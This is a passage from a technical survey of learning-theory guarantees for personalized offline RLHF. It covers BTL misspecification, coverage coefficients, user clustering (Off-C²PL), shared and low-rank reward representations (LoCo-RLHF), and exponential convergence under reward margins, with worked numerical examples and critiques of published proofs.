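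The actual gap can be much smaller than the bound, because the bound combines several worst cases. The bound treats every choice as if it were as uninformative as the most one-sided one, and it allows for the error in the 768 weights to point in the direction that does the most damage to the chosen policy. Experimenters can therefore measure small gaps at sample sizes where the bound is above 2.

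Such a bound therefore describes how the loss scales. It helps a developer decide whether to collect more comparisons or more varied ones, and shows that a large K can cancel the benefit of a large dataset. It does not guarantee that a particular language model is close to optimal for a particular person.

### Choices that do not fit the BTL model

The numbers above assume that the model is right. Suppose a user picks the first reply over the second 70% of the time, the second over the third 70% of the time, and the third over the first 70% of the time. Under BTL, the log-odds around this cycle must sum to zero, but here they sum to about 2.5. If the record contains each pair equally often, the maximum likelihood estimate gives all three replies the same reward, even with unlimited data. No reward function can produce these choices under BTL, so the suboptimality gap that the theorem bounds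 is undefined.

Zhan and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by replacing the sigmoid with any known increasing function. This allows for different kinds of noise but still rules out cyclic preferences.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves results that hold even when BTL fails. These results relate the training loss to the errors that matter, with an extra term for the misfit. This term, the "minimizability gap", is the difference between the lowest average loss that any single reward function can achieve and the lowest average loss if the learner could choose a different function for each comparison. It is zero if BTL holds and the true reward is in the class. In the cycle, a single function can do no better than predict 50% for every pair, an average loss of 0.69, whereas separate functions could predict 70% each time, for a loss of 0.61. The gap of 0.08 remains however much data the learner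 has.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the same failure for policies trained without a separate reward model. It distinguishes the case where no reward function can represent the preferences from the case where a suitable reward function exists but the available policies are too restricted to express it.

### Features that leave something out

A user's rewards may be consistent but depend on something φ does not measure. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 on religious content and 0.2 on practical advice. With the features from the bereavement example, this user's reward is 0.64 for the faith-based reply and 0.12 for the secular one. If φ measures only practical advice, the data show only that the user tends to choose the reply without advice, and the learner estimates a weight of −0.87 on practical advice. More comparisons of this pair reduce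 the uncertainty around that estimate. The learner would then give this user less practical advice in other contexts too, although the true weight is positive.

The results in *Mind the Gap* also cover rewards outside the class, but a good fit to the recorded choices does not prove that the features are complete. In this example, a weight of −0.87 perfectly predicts the choices between the two recorded replies, so the misfit is zero. The mistake shows up only in comparisons where the advice varies and the religious content stays the same.

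### Rare contexts

The bound limits only the average loss, so the policy can still have large losses in a few contexts. If reward differences can reach 2, a policy that meets a bound of 0.1 could lose the full 2 in 5% of conversations.

Das and colleagues bound the largest loss in any context, but their learner chooses which comparisons to request. The minimum-eigenvalue approach gives a similar bound for a fixed record. If the record is informative in every direction and feature vectors have length at most 1, the greedy policy loses at most 2R/√s in every context at once. This is an advantage over the bound with K, which concerns only average features. But with d = 768, n = 1,000 and C = 1, 2R/√s is at least 230, so the record would have to be enormous for this bound to be useful.

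### A coefficient that nobody can calculate

The coverage coefficient K depends on π*_u, the policy the learner is trying to find. A developer can therefore prove that the gap is small if K is small, but cannot check whether K is small. For general reward classes, checking is harder still because the coefficient is a maximum over all the functions in the class. Pace and colleagues describe such coefficients as "challenging to measure" and report the accuracy of their fitted models instead.

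The developer can calculate a bound without knowing the unknown policy. One such bound uses the smallest eigenvalue, which depends only on the recorded pairs and the features, but this bound is much weaker. Another option is to compute an upper confidence bound on the expected reward of every policy, take the highest one, and subtract the lower confidence bound of the chosen policy. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the gap cannot exceed this difference. But the difference will be large whenever the recorded pairs don't rule out that some unfamiliar response is excellent.

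A learner that can ask an expert for preferences can remove the coverage coefficient from the reward part of the bound. Pace and colleagues start with a record of behaviour that contains no preferences, then ask an expert to compare sequences. If the learner takes these sequences from the record, the coefficient remains. If it uses a learned model to simulate sequences from policies that could still be optimal, the coefficient disappears, though the record must still cover how the situation changes under the optimal policy. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the second method needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the optimum on a 100-point scale, while the first needed about 640, even when it picked the pairs with the most uncertain outcome.

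Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a record that already contains comparisons. Their learner repeatedly asks the user about the two responses whose feature difference is most uncertain given the data so far. Their Theorem 2 gives a bound in which the smallest eigenvalue includes the new answers, plus a further N/d for N questions. The benefit is greatest when the record is weak in only a few directions. Their Lemma 5 shows that if d* directions are much weaker than the rest, N questions raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least N/d*, rounded down. With 10 weak directions out of 768, 500 questions add at least 50, whereas 500 comparisons of the same length spread evenly over all directions would add less than 1. The lemma assumes that the learner can find a pair of responses with any feature difference up to length 1, which is unlikely with real text. In their experiments, the learner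 began with 20% of the data and asked 500 questions. Its gap was still 57.5% smaller than with randomly chosen questions on the Reddit data, and 18% smaller on synthetic data.

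## Using other users' comparisons

A typical annotator makes far fewer comparisons than a useful bound requires, so the learner could also use other people's. This helps if those people have similar tastes and does harm otherwise. Users A and B from the bereavement example pick the faith-based reply 73% and 27% of the time. If A compares the two replies ten times, A will pick the faith-based reply in a majority of the comparisons with probability 90%. If the learner adds 90 comparisons from users like B, the expected share of choices for the faith-based reply falls to 32%, and the learner will almost certainly give A the secular reply.

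One remedy is to cluster users who appear to have nearly the same weights and pool comparisons only within each cluster. Another is to assume that all users' weights share a structure, learn that structure from everyone's comparisons, and then estimate only a few numbers for each user.

### Finding similar users

Liu and colleagues call their clustering algorithm Off-C²PL, short for Offline Connection-based Clustering of Preference Learning. It assumes one weight vector per cluster. The separation is the smallest distance between any two clusters' vectors, and the learner usually does not know it. The algorithm has four steps.

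1. **Estimate each user's weights separately.** The learner computes the regularised MLE θ̂_u from user u's own comparisons, and a confidence radius CI_u around it.
2. **Connect similar users.** Starting from a graph with no links, the learner connects users u and v if ‖θ̂_u − θ̂_v‖ + α(CI_u + CI_v) < γ̂. The number α is at least 1, and a larger α makes the rule more cautious. The threshold γ̂ has nothing to do with the sigmoid slope γ of earlier sections.
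3. **Pool the comparisons.** The learner combines the test user's comparisons with those of the user's direct neighbours in the graph, and computes a new estimate θ̃_u and a new information matrix M̃_u.
4. **Choose a policy pessimistically.** The learner maximises the lower confidence bound on expected reward, as a single-user learner would, but uses θ̃_u and M̃_u.

The radius in the first step is

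CI_u = 9.5 · [ √(0.105λ) + 2√( d log(1 + 0.42N_u/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ) ) ] / √λ_min(M_u)

Here U is the number of users, and M_u is 9.5λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of the outer products of u's feature differences. The factor 9.5 is the inverse slope for reward differences of up to 2. The radius depends on the smallest eigenvalue of M_u, so a thousand comparisons that all concern the same feature do not make the radius small.

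With high probability, every user's true weights lie within CI_u of the estimate, so by the triangle inequality the true weights of two connected users differ by less than γ̂. If γ̂ is no larger than the separation, two connected users belong to the same cluster.

Online clustering methods usually start with every pair of users connected and delete a link once there is enough evidence that the two users differ. In a fixed dataset, many users never have enough comparisons to delete a link, so the learner would keep pooling users whose preferences differ. Off-C²PL therefore connects two users only if there is evidence that they are alike. It also pools only direct neighbours. If A is connected to B, and B to C, it does not use C's comparisons to estimate A's preferences unless A and C are also connected. Without this rule, a chain of small differences could lead it to pool users with very different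 tastes.

### Noise and bias

Pooling reduces the noise in the estimate, but it adds a bias if some neighbours have different weights from the test user. Theorem 1 of the paper covers both. In its simpler form, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

SubOpt_u(π̂) ≤ Õ( √d · (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √λ_min(M̃_u) )

N_W is the number of pooled comparisons from neighbours whose weights differ from the test user's. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The 1 in the brackets represents the noise, and γ̂√N_W represents the bias. The denominator grows as the learner pools more comparisons, if they are informative in every direction. When γ̂ = 0, the learner pools no other users' comparisons, and the result reduces to the single-user bound.

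The bias term comes from differences between users' choice probabilities. A dissimilar neighbour's weights differ from the test user's by less than γ̂, and a feature difference has length at most 2, so the two users' reward differences for a given pair differ by less than 2γ̂. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so their choice probabilities differ by less than γ̂/2. In the proof, adding up these errors over all N_W comparisons gives an error in θ̃_u of at most γ̂√(dN_W)/2.

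That figure should be about 9.5 times larger. The proof divides both the noise and the bias by the smallest slope, but its final line and the lemma's statement omit the division for the bias. The Õ in Theorem 1 hides constants, so the theorem's form is unaffected, but a bound computed with explicit constants needs the missing factor.

Corollary 1 makes the trade-off easier to see by adding an assumption called item regularity. It requires that the recorded pairs come from a distribution that is informative in every direction. A constant λ̃_a measures the information per comparison in the weakest direction, and the bound becomes

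SubOpt_u(π̂) ≤ Õ( √(d/λ̃_a) · ( √(1/N_V) + γ̂√(N_W/N_V) ) )

where N_V is the number of pooled comparisons from all users, including the test user. The table leaves out the common factor √(d/λ̃_a), so its entries are useful only for comparison with each other. Each user has made 100 comparisons, except in the last row, and γ̂ is 0.2.

| Users pooled | Comparisons | Noise | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
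| The test user alone | 100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Ten identical users | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Ten identical, one dissimilar | 1,100 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Ten identical, two dissimilar | 1,200 | 0.029 | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Ten identical, ten dissimilar | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.141 | 0.164 |
| The same twenty, 10,000 comparisons each | 200,000 | 0.002 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

Pooling comparisons from ten identical users cuts the bound on the suboptimality gap by more than two thirds. Adding ten dissimilar users to the pool raises the bound to 0.164, which is worse than not pooling. More data from the same twenty people hardly helps, because half the comparisons still come from dissimilar users and the bias stays the same. With 10,000 comparisons from the test user alone, the bound would be 0.01.

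The table probably overstates the harm done by dissimilar users when it shows one in eleven undoing most of the benefit of pooling. The bias grows with the square root of the dissimilar share because the proof allows for dissimilar users supplying nearly all the information. Under item regularity, everyone's comparisons are about equally informative, so one eleventh of the comparisons supplies about one eleventh of the information. Putting this into the same proof makes the bias proportional to the share itself. The total is then 0.048 with one dissimilar user and 0.062 with two. With ten it is 0.122, so pooling is still worse than learning from the test user alone.

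Real users in a cluster will rarely have exactly the same weights. Liu and colleagues handle this by treating each person as a separate cluster, so every neighbour counts as dissimilar, even one whose weights are very close to the test user's. Suppose the test user and nine such neighbours have 100 comparisons each. By Corollary 1, pooling beats learning alone if γ̂ is below about 0.07. With 10,000 comparisons each, γ̂ would have to be below about 0.007. The more comparisons a user has made, the more alike the neighbours must be for their data to help.

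If the learner can ask the test user extra questions, as in the second algorithm in the last section, the new answers reduce the bias as well as the noise. They add to the information matrix without adding to N_W, so the comparisons of dissimilar users have less influence. However, the algorithm keeps the neighbours it found in the original record, and doesn't use the new answers to find better ones.

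### Which policy the coverage term describes

The fuller form of Theorem 1, Equation (7) in the paper, has a coverage term in place of the smallest eigenvalue. Write

cov(π) = ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{M̃_u⁻¹}

for the coverage term of policy π, where φ̄(π) is the policy's average feature vector and v the reference vector, as before. This version divides by the total information instead of the average per comparison, so it shrinks as the record grows. Equation (7) prints the coverage term of the learned policy, cov(π̂), while the text below it describes coverage of the optimal policy. The difference matters because only a guarantee in terms of the optimal policy tolerates poor coverage of bad responses.

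The proof in the paper's Appendix B.4 splits the gap into the three terms used earlier for a single user. Let β be the multiplier in the pessimistic penalty, and let b be the bound on the bias in θ̃_u. The optimal policy's undervaluation is at most (2β + b) · cov(π*_u). The middle term is at most zero, as before. The penalty covers the noise in the learned policy's value but leaves out the bias, so the learner can still overvalue the learned policy by b · cov(π̂). Together these give

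SubOpt_u(π̂) ≤ (2β + b) · cov(π*_u) + b · cov(π̂)

The last step of the proof replaces cov(π̂) with cov(π*_u) without justification, and Equation (7) then uses the learned policy throughout the bound.

If the learner pools no dissimilar users, b is zero and the bound is 2β · cov(π*_u). In this case the text is correct and the printed equation has the wrong policy. If the learner does pool dissimilar users, the proof supports neither the text nor the equation, and the bound also depends on the learned policy's coverage. The bound that uses the smallest eigenvalue holds in both cases, since that eigenvalue limits both coverage terms.

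A larger penalty would fix the proof. If the learner uses β + b as the multiplier, the penalty also covers the bias, and the gap is at most 2(β + b) · cov(π*_u), the expression at the end of the published proof. But b depends on how many comparisons come from dissimilar neighbours, which the learner does not know. Assuming that all the neighbours are dissimilar would be safe but could make the policy so cautious that it gains nothing from pooling.

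### Setting the threshold

If the learner knows the separation, the best choice is to set γ̂ equal to it. The bias is then zero, and a smaller γ̂ would only exclude similar users. When the separation is unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate a threshold from the users who are clearly different from the test user. For each other user v, they compute a lower and an upper limit on the true difference in weights:

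lower = ‖θ̂_u − θ̂_v‖ − α(CI_u + CI_v)

upper = ‖θ̂_u − θ̂_v‖ + α(CI_u + CI_v)

Users with a positive lower limit are clearly different. The "underestimation policy" sets γ̂ to the smallest lower limit among these users, and the "overestimation policy" sets it to their smallest upper limit.

Suppose every radius is 0.1, α is 1, and there are three other users:

| User | Estimated distance | Lower limit | Upper limit | Connected if γ̂ = 0.3 | Connected if γ̂ = 0.7 |
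|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| S | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | No | No |

Only S is clearly different, so underestimation gives γ̂ = 0.3 and overestimation gives 0.7. The connection rule requires the estimated distance plus 0.2 to be below γ̂, so underestimation connects only P. Overestimation also connects Q, whose true distance from the test user could be anything up to 0.35. When all the radii are equal and α is 1, overestimation pools everyone who is not clearly different.

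Liu and colleagues recommend underestimation when bias is the greater danger, for example when annotators come from very different regions or the system gives advice on health or education. They recommend overestimation when users have short but fairly similar histories, or when there are many features. Underestimation does not guarantee zero bias, because a user with different weights but little data may not be clearly different and could have a true distance below the threshold. Their Theorem 3 shows that any dissimilar neighbour included this way belongs to a pair in which at least one user has limited information.

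When no user is clearly different from the test user, both policies set γ̂ to zero, and the learner pools no other user's comparisons. A service whose users all had the same tastes would then get no benefit from having many users. A developer who uses these policies needs a separate fallback for that case.

### Users who cannot find a match

The algorithm needs precise estimates of both users before it can match them. Even if their estimates agree exactly, it connects them only if CI_u + CI_v is below γ̂. Suppose there are only two features and ten users, each with 100 comparisons split evenly between the features, and the feature differences are as large as the model allows. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, each radius is about 5.8, so CI_u + CI_v is about 11.6. The weight vectors have length at most 1, so two users can differ by at most 2, and any γ̂ small enough to separate users is too small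 to connect any of them.

Identical users would each need at least 700,000 comparisons to be connected at γ̂ = 0.2. With 768 features and 1,000 comparisons per user, the radius is at least 93. These figures reflect how conservative the bound is more than how uncertain the weights are. In the example with two features, the ordinary standard error of each weight is below 0.2. A developer could use a smaller radius and might pool the right people, but Theorem 1 would no longer guarantee it.

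Item regularity does not help much. In that version of the algorithm, two users can be connected only if each has made at least

N_min = (16/λ̃_a²) · log(8Ud/(λ̃_a²δ))

comparisons. With two features and perfectly balanced data, that is about 30 comparisons. With 768 features, λ̃_a is at most 4/768, and N_min is about 15 million.

The rule also limits how far pooling can improve coverage. Liu and colleagues present pooling as a remedy for poor coverage, and it can help in a direction where the test user's own record is somewhat weak. But if the record has no information in some direction, for example because the user never saw a faith-based reply, the smallest eigenvalue of M_u is 9.5λ, and under the conditions of the paper's Lemma 2 the radius is at least 7. A threshold below 7 then can't connect this user to anyone. The same is true of a person with no comparisons, although the paper gives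 "cold-start" recommendation, which means serving new users, as an application.

A different algorithm could make better use of the cluster assumption. Suppose the learner knows there are only two clusters, one with A's weights, (0.8, −0.6), and the other with B's, (−0.8, 0.6). If a new user's comparisons concern only practical advice and show a dislike of it, the learner can place the user in A's cluster and infer a liking for religious content. Off-C²PL can't make this inference because it compares the whole weight vector and uses the radius of the worst-covered direction.

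### Learning common features

Clustering requires people who agree on everything. Two users who agree about length and tone but disagree about religion cannot share data, even though much of what the learner needs to know about them is the same. Park and colleagues instead assume that everyone judges responses by the same short list of qualities and differs only in how much weight each quality gets:

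r_u(x, a) = θ_u · ψ(φ(x, a))

The function ψ, called the common representation, turns the original d features into k new ones, with k much smaller than d. The learner estimates ψ and all the users' weights together by maximizing the probability of all their recorded choices, then computes a policy for each user. The function can be a neural network, and the rule that turns reward differences into choice probabilities can be more general than BTL.

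A common representation helps because it leaves each user fewer weights to estimate from their own comparisons. Suppose 1,000 users have made 67 comparisons each, d is 768, k is 32, and ψ is a matrix. A user alone would estimate 768 weights from 67 comparisons. With a common representation, the 1,000 users together estimate the 24,576 entries of the matrix from 67,000 comparisons, and each user estimates only 32 personal weights. The bounds in the last section grow with the square root of the number of parameters per comparison, which is 3.4 for a user alone, 0.6 for the common matrix and 0.7 for the personal weights. If more people join, the error in the matrix falls, but the error in a user's own weights falls only when that user makes more comparisons.

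The theory assumes that the users' weight vectors are diverse enough to span all k dimensions, and A and B show what can go wrong when they are not. Their vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so even a thousand users of these two types vary along only one line. To predict their choices perfectly, the learner needs only one feature, 0.8 times the religious content minus 0.6 times the practical advice. This feature is useless for a new user who likes both qualities and has weights (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. However many comparisons the new user makes, no weight on that feature can express a liking for both.

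Disagreements among other users bias clustering, but they make it possible to learn a common representation. Groups that agree on most things could be the worst case, because a quality that matters equally to everyone already in the data may be hard to separate from the others. The bound also assumes that some function in the chosen class describes everyone's rewards exactly.

When Park and colleagues train one model per cluster, the clusters share a common representation and each has its own k weights. This suits users who have made too few comparisons to estimate even k personal weights. SharedRep-RLHF, which Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in September 2025, applies to groups whose membership is known. It learns common features from all the groups and separate weights for each one. The learner then has fewer numbers to estimate from a small minority's data than if it fitted a whole reward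 model to that group.

### Predicting weights from user features

A common representation still requires some comparisons from each user. Lee and colleagues avoid this in LoCo-RLHF, short for Low-rank Contextual RLHF, by predicting the weights from the user features z. Their reward is

r(z, x, a) = zᵀ Θ φ(x, a)

The matrix Θ has a row for each user feature and a column for each response feature. A user with feature vector z has the weight vector Θᵀz, so two users with the same features have the same weights.

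With 50 user features and 768 response features, Θ has 38,400 entries. Assuming that Θ has a low rank k reduces the number of parameters to estimate. A matrix of rank k can be written as a sum of k terms, so the reward is a sum of k products, each of a user score and a response score. One product might combine a score for how much explanation a person wants with a score for how technical the answer is. In the simplest case, rank 1, everybody could have the same tastes but choose with different degrees of consistency.

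The algorithm, which Lee and colleagues call Pessimism in Reduced Subspace, has three stages.

**Finding the subspace.** The learner uses part of the comparisons to find the rank-k matrix Θ that makes the choices in them most probable. It writes Θ as UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each, and alternates between adjusting U and adjusting V. The result gives the k combinations of user features and the k combinations of response features that matter.

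This problem is not convex, so the learner could get stuck at a poor solution. The theorem assumes a starting point close enough to the true matrix. In the experiments, the starting point is the ordinary MLE without the rank limit, which means first estimating all 38,400 entries. This is a reasonable start when the record is large, but nothing guarantees that the first estimate is close enough when the record is small, which is when the low rank would help most.

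**Reducing the problem.** The learner rotates the features so that the k important combinations come first, which divides the true matrix into four blocks. The block that pairs unimportant user features with unimportant response features would be zero if the learner had found the subspaces exactly. Otherwise it is the product of two errors, one for the user side and one for the response side, so the bound on it shrinks with the square of the error in estimating Θ. The learner drops this block, puts the other entries into one long vector, and solves a second, convex problem to estimate that vector from the remaining comparisons.

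The learner builds a confidence set for the shorter vector and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set, as Zhu and colleagues do for a single weight vector. The set's radius includes an allowance for the dropped block.

Splitting the data keeps the choices used to select the subspace separate from those used to measure the uncertainty. Off-C²PL instead uses the same choices to pick the neighbours and to fit the pooled estimate, but its proof applies a noise bound for a set of neighbours fixed in advance. A bound that holds for every possible set of neighbours would need an extra term that grows with the number of users.

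The main theorem for LoCo-RLHF states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) = O( C* · √( ((d_z + d)k + log(1/δ)) / N ) )

Here d_z is the number of user features, N is the number of comparisons from all users, and C* is the coverage coefficient in the reduced space. With 50 user features, 768 response features and rank 3, there are (50 + 768) × 3 = 2,454 parameters instead of 38,400. If the constants and coverage are equal, the bound is about a quarter as large, or the learner reaches the same bound with about a sixteenth of the comparisons. Each additional user feature adds three parameters instead of 768.

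To bring the square root down to 0.1, the learner would need about 245,000 comparisons with the low-rank model and 3.8 million without it. At 67 comparisons per person, that means roughly 3,700 annotators instead of 57,000. The true requirement is larger in both cases, because this calculation leaves out the slope of the sigmoid and sets the coverage coefficient to 1.

The first stage is difficult if one of the k products has little influence on people's choices. The singular values of Θ measure the products' strengths, and the stage's error bound grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero one. Similarly, the learner in Park and colleagues' model can't discover a dimension of taste if the recorded users hardly vary along it. The theorem also requires the record to be informative about every combination of a user feature and a response feature, so a low rank reduces the number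 of parameters but not the need for varied data.

### A guarantee for one person

Lee and colleagues bound the gap averaged over users and contexts, but the users in that average need not match the recorded population. If the average covers only one person's features, the theorem bounds that person's gap, and the difficulty is then reflected in C*.

Suppose the user features only mark which of several groups a person belongs to, and the pairs people compare do not depend on their group. For a group that supplied 1% of the comparisons, C* can be up to 1/√0.01 = 10 times what it would be if everyone belonged to that group. If the matrix does not have low rank, the result is the same as learning from the group's own comparisons alone. A low rank can reduce the penalty, because dropping part of the matrix never increases the coverage coefficient, but C* can still be larger for a small group than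 for a large one.

The approaches differ in what they assume and in what they can offer a new user:

| Approach | Assumption about users | A user with few comparisons | A user with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | None about other users | A weak bound | A default policy |
| Off-C²PL | Some others have nearly the same weights | Usually no match, so the same weak bound | A default policy |
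| Common representation | All use the same k qualities, and their weights are diverse | A bound that depends on k instead of d | No personal guarantee |
| LoCo-RLHF | User features determine the weights, through a matrix of low rank | A bound from everyone's data | The same bound |

The "default policy" in the table comes from the pessimistic rule. With no comparisons, the regularised estimate of every weight is zero, so only the penalty remains, and the learner picks the policy whose average features are closest to the reference vector v, whoever the user is. For this user, the theory gives no better bound on the gap than 2, the general limit in Liu and colleagues' model.

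Clustering is a special case of low-rank structure. If users fall into three clusters, the table of everyone's weights has only three distinct rows, so its rank is at most 3. With 1,000 users and 768 features, three clusters require 2,304 weights plus a cluster label for each user, while a general rank-3 table needs up to (1,000 + 768) × 3 = 5,304 numbers. The extra numbers let each user combine the three underlying patterns of taste in a different way.

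LoCo-RLHF claims the most for new users but relies on the strongest assumption about them. If A and B have the same recorded features, they get the same policy, and more comparisons from other people cannot correct this. A few comparisons from the new user could, but the model has no personal weights, so the user's own choices count only as 67 more observations about people with those features.

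## How reward margins and KL penalties change the guarantee

The bounds so far fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, with or without other users' data, but some papers prove much faster rates. When the best action is better than the rest by a clear margin, the suboptimality gap can fall exponentially in n. When the objective includes a KL penalty, a penalised version of the gap can fall as 1/n. Both results are consistent with the earlier bounds, because the first concerns a fixed problem and the second a different objective.

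### Two actions and a margin

Suppose a user compares the same two actions n times, and the first has a reward Δ higher than the second. The learner picks whichever action won more often. Under the BTL model the first action wins each comparison with probability σ(Δ), so the learner makes a mistake only if the better action loses about half the comparisons or more. The probability of this falls exponentially in n, and a mistake costs Δ, so

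expected loss ≤ Δ · exp(−cnΔ²)

The standard Chernoff bound gives a c of at least 0.108 if Δ is at most 2. The table shows the expected loss itself, which is smaller than this bound.

| Margin Δ | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.0045 | Below 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| The worst margin for each n | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.0085 |

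In each of the first three rows, the problem stays the same as the record grows, and the loss eventually falls exponentially. In the last row, the problem changes with n. The worst margin is about 1.5/√n, because a larger margin is easier to detect and misjudging a smaller one loses little reward. The loss at the worst margin is about 0.34/√n, which halves whenever n quadruples. The minimax lower bound of Zhu and colleagues corresponds to the last row, because it allows a different hard problem for every n.

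In the row for Δ = 0.05, increasing the record from 100 to 1,600 comparisons cuts the loss by less than two thirds. The exponential rate can be of little use in practice because the fast decline begins only when n is well above 1/Δ², which is 400 here.

When there are many contexts, those with the smallest margins determine how fast the average loss shrinks. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the user makes n comparisons in each context. The expected loss, averaged over these margins, is then about 1/n. This shrinks faster than 1/√n but not exponentially, because for any n, some contexts have margins too small to detect. The average can shrink exponentially only if the margins have a positive lower bound.

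### RL-LOW and the hardness of a problem

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, extend this argument to linear rewards with finitely many contexts and actions. Their algorithm is called RL-LOW, short for Reinforcement Learning with Locally Optimal Weights. It estimates the reward difference between two actions, i and j, in four steps:

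1. For each pair in the record, compute how often one action beat the other.
2. Limit these win rates to the range that the assumed maximum reward allows, and convert them into log-odds. Under the BTL model, the log-odds estimate the reward difference of the recorded pair.
3. Write the feature difference between i and j as a weighted sum of the recorded feature differences. Many sets of weights may work, so choose the set that gives the least noisy estimate.
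4. Add up the log-odds with these weights.

The third step lets the learner compare actions that the user never compared directly. It also keeps the learner from relying too heavily on pairs with few comparisons. In each context, the learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward, without a penalty for uncertainty.

For a fixed problem and large enough n, Chen and Tan prove that the expected suboptimality gap satisfies

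E[SubOpt(π̂)] ≤ exp( −n / (C · H) ), where H = max over x and a ≠ a* of γ(x, a) / Δ(x, a)²

Here a* is the best action in context x, and Δ(x, a) is the reward lost by choosing a instead. The constant C depends only on the limit on rewards. γ(x, a), which is unrelated to the sigmoid slope, measures how noisy the estimate of Δ(x, a) is. It is the squared length of the feature difference between a* and a, measured with the inverse of the information matrix. This is the square of a coverage coefficient for that pair. H is large when the record contains little information about the difference between the best action and a close competitor.

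Users A and B from the two-context example show how much H can vary. Suppose each action in each context has its own feature, and 70% of a user's comparisons concern x₁ and 30% concern x₂. A's margins are 0.8 and 0.6, so H = 1/(0.3 × 0.6²), or about 9. B's margins are 0.7 and 0.2, so H is about 83. B needs to make about nine times as many comparisons as A to get the same exponent, because B only slightly prefers one reply to the error message over the other.

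The context distribution ρ does not appear in H, so a rare context with a small margin can determine the exponential rate even if it contributes very little to the average loss at realistic sample sizes.

H also depends on how well the data cover bad actions, because its maximum includes every action except the best. In the four-action example where the greedy policy fails, only one of the n comparisons gives information about the first feature. H then equals n once n exceeds about 100, so n/H stays at 1 and the exponential bound does not improve with more data. Chen and Tan's theorem does not apply to this example because it assumes that the proportion of each type of comparison stays fixed as n grows.

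Every method needs some coverage. If the feature difference between two actions in some context is not a combination of the recorded differences, Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can make the gap vanish on every problem with that record. They also prove a lower bound for problems in which one competitor is clearly the hardest to rule out, with a ratio γ/Δ² at least four times that of any other. Each such problem has a counterpart with the same record design, different reward weights, and hardness between H and 8H. For large n, any algorithm's expected gaps on the two problems add up to at least exp(−n/(C′H)). The proof needs two problems because a learner that ignores the data could guess right on one of them.

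The exponents in the upper and lower bounds depend on H in the same way but have different constants, so the exponent's exact size is unknown. RL-LOW also has a worst-case bound that holds for every n and falls as 1/√n. The high-probability bound of Zhu and colleagues, converted to a bound on the expected gap, falls slightly more slowly, as √(log n / n).

Chen and Tan compared RL-LOW with the pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues on one synthetic problem with two contexts, ten actions and five features, averaging the results over 200 runs. RL-LOW did worse on small datasets but better above about 150 comparisons. This is not evidence for the exponential rate, because 150 comparisons are too few for the exponential decline to have begun. The margin between the best two actions was only 0.05, so H was probably above 1,000.

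### Exponential rates for many users

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang proves a similar result for a finite group of users who share a representation, with separate weights for each user. The result bounds AvgGap, the users' average gap. The learner fits the representation and all the weights together by maximum likelihood, then gives each user the response with the highest estimated reward.

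The theorem has two main conditions. First, the possible reward functions must form a compact set and vary continuously with their parameters, which rules out unlimited weights. Second, there must be a single margin Δ_min > 0 such that, in almost every context, each user's best response has a reward at least Δ_min higher than any other response. This margin must hold for every reward function the learner considers possible, including the wrong ones.

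Together, these conditions leave only finitely many rules for choosing the best response. If two reward functions differ by less than Δ_min/2 everywhere, they have the same best responses, and a compact set can contain only finitely many functions that are at least that far apart. A learned policy's suboptimality gap is therefore either exactly zero or at least some fixed positive number. Once the learner has enough data to rule out the wrong rules, its policy is optimal for every user in almost every context.

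Kang also assumes that the responses in the record are independent draws from the reference policy, and defines the best response as the best one that this policy can produce. The record then covers every relevant response by construction, so the theorem needs no coverage coefficient. With n comparisons from all users together, the expected gap is at most

2 Δ_max N e^{−cn}

where Δ_max limits the largest possible loss and N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. To reduce the expected gap to ε, the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Kang proves that no method can improve on this dependence on ε if the class contains two reward functions with different best responses.

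On average over pairs from the reference policy, every wrong reward function with a positive gap fits the choices worse than the true one does. The constant c is proportional to the square of the smallest such difference in fit. If the reference policy rarely produces the best response, few pairs are informative about that response and c is extremely small, so the guarantee still depends on coverage through c.

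Even with good coverage, the guarantee is weak. Suppose there is one user, one context and two replies that the reference policy gives equally often, and the learner knows that the rewards differ by 0.2 but not which reply is better. Kang's formula gives c of about one millionth, so each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about 2.4 million more comparisons. A direct calculation shows that about 920 more are enough. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding the rate but not for deciding how much data to collect.

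Kang's offline simulation used 10, 50 and 100 users. Each user had 100 contexts with 100 possible responses, and rewards depended on ten hidden qualities. The data contained up to 100,000 comparisons of randomly chosen responses. For all three numbers of users, the average gap fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theory predicts. But Kang tested only one problem instance with one random seed for each number of users, and constructed the rewards so that the smallest margin was 0.2. The simulation therefore shows how the gap behaves when a margin exists, but doesn't test whether real preferences have one. The largest datasets also contained 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons per user, far more than a typical annotator makes.

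A uniform margin is hard to justify for language models. Two replies that differ by one comma have almost the same reward, so there is usually another reply nearly as good as the best one. Kang argues that annotators often disagree about close pairs, and that it is reasonable to ignore differences too small to notice. That would mean treating nearly equivalent replies as a single action. The learner would still lose a little by choosing the wrong version of the best reply, and the exponential bound would apply only to the rest of the loss.

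### Does the offline result need diverse users?

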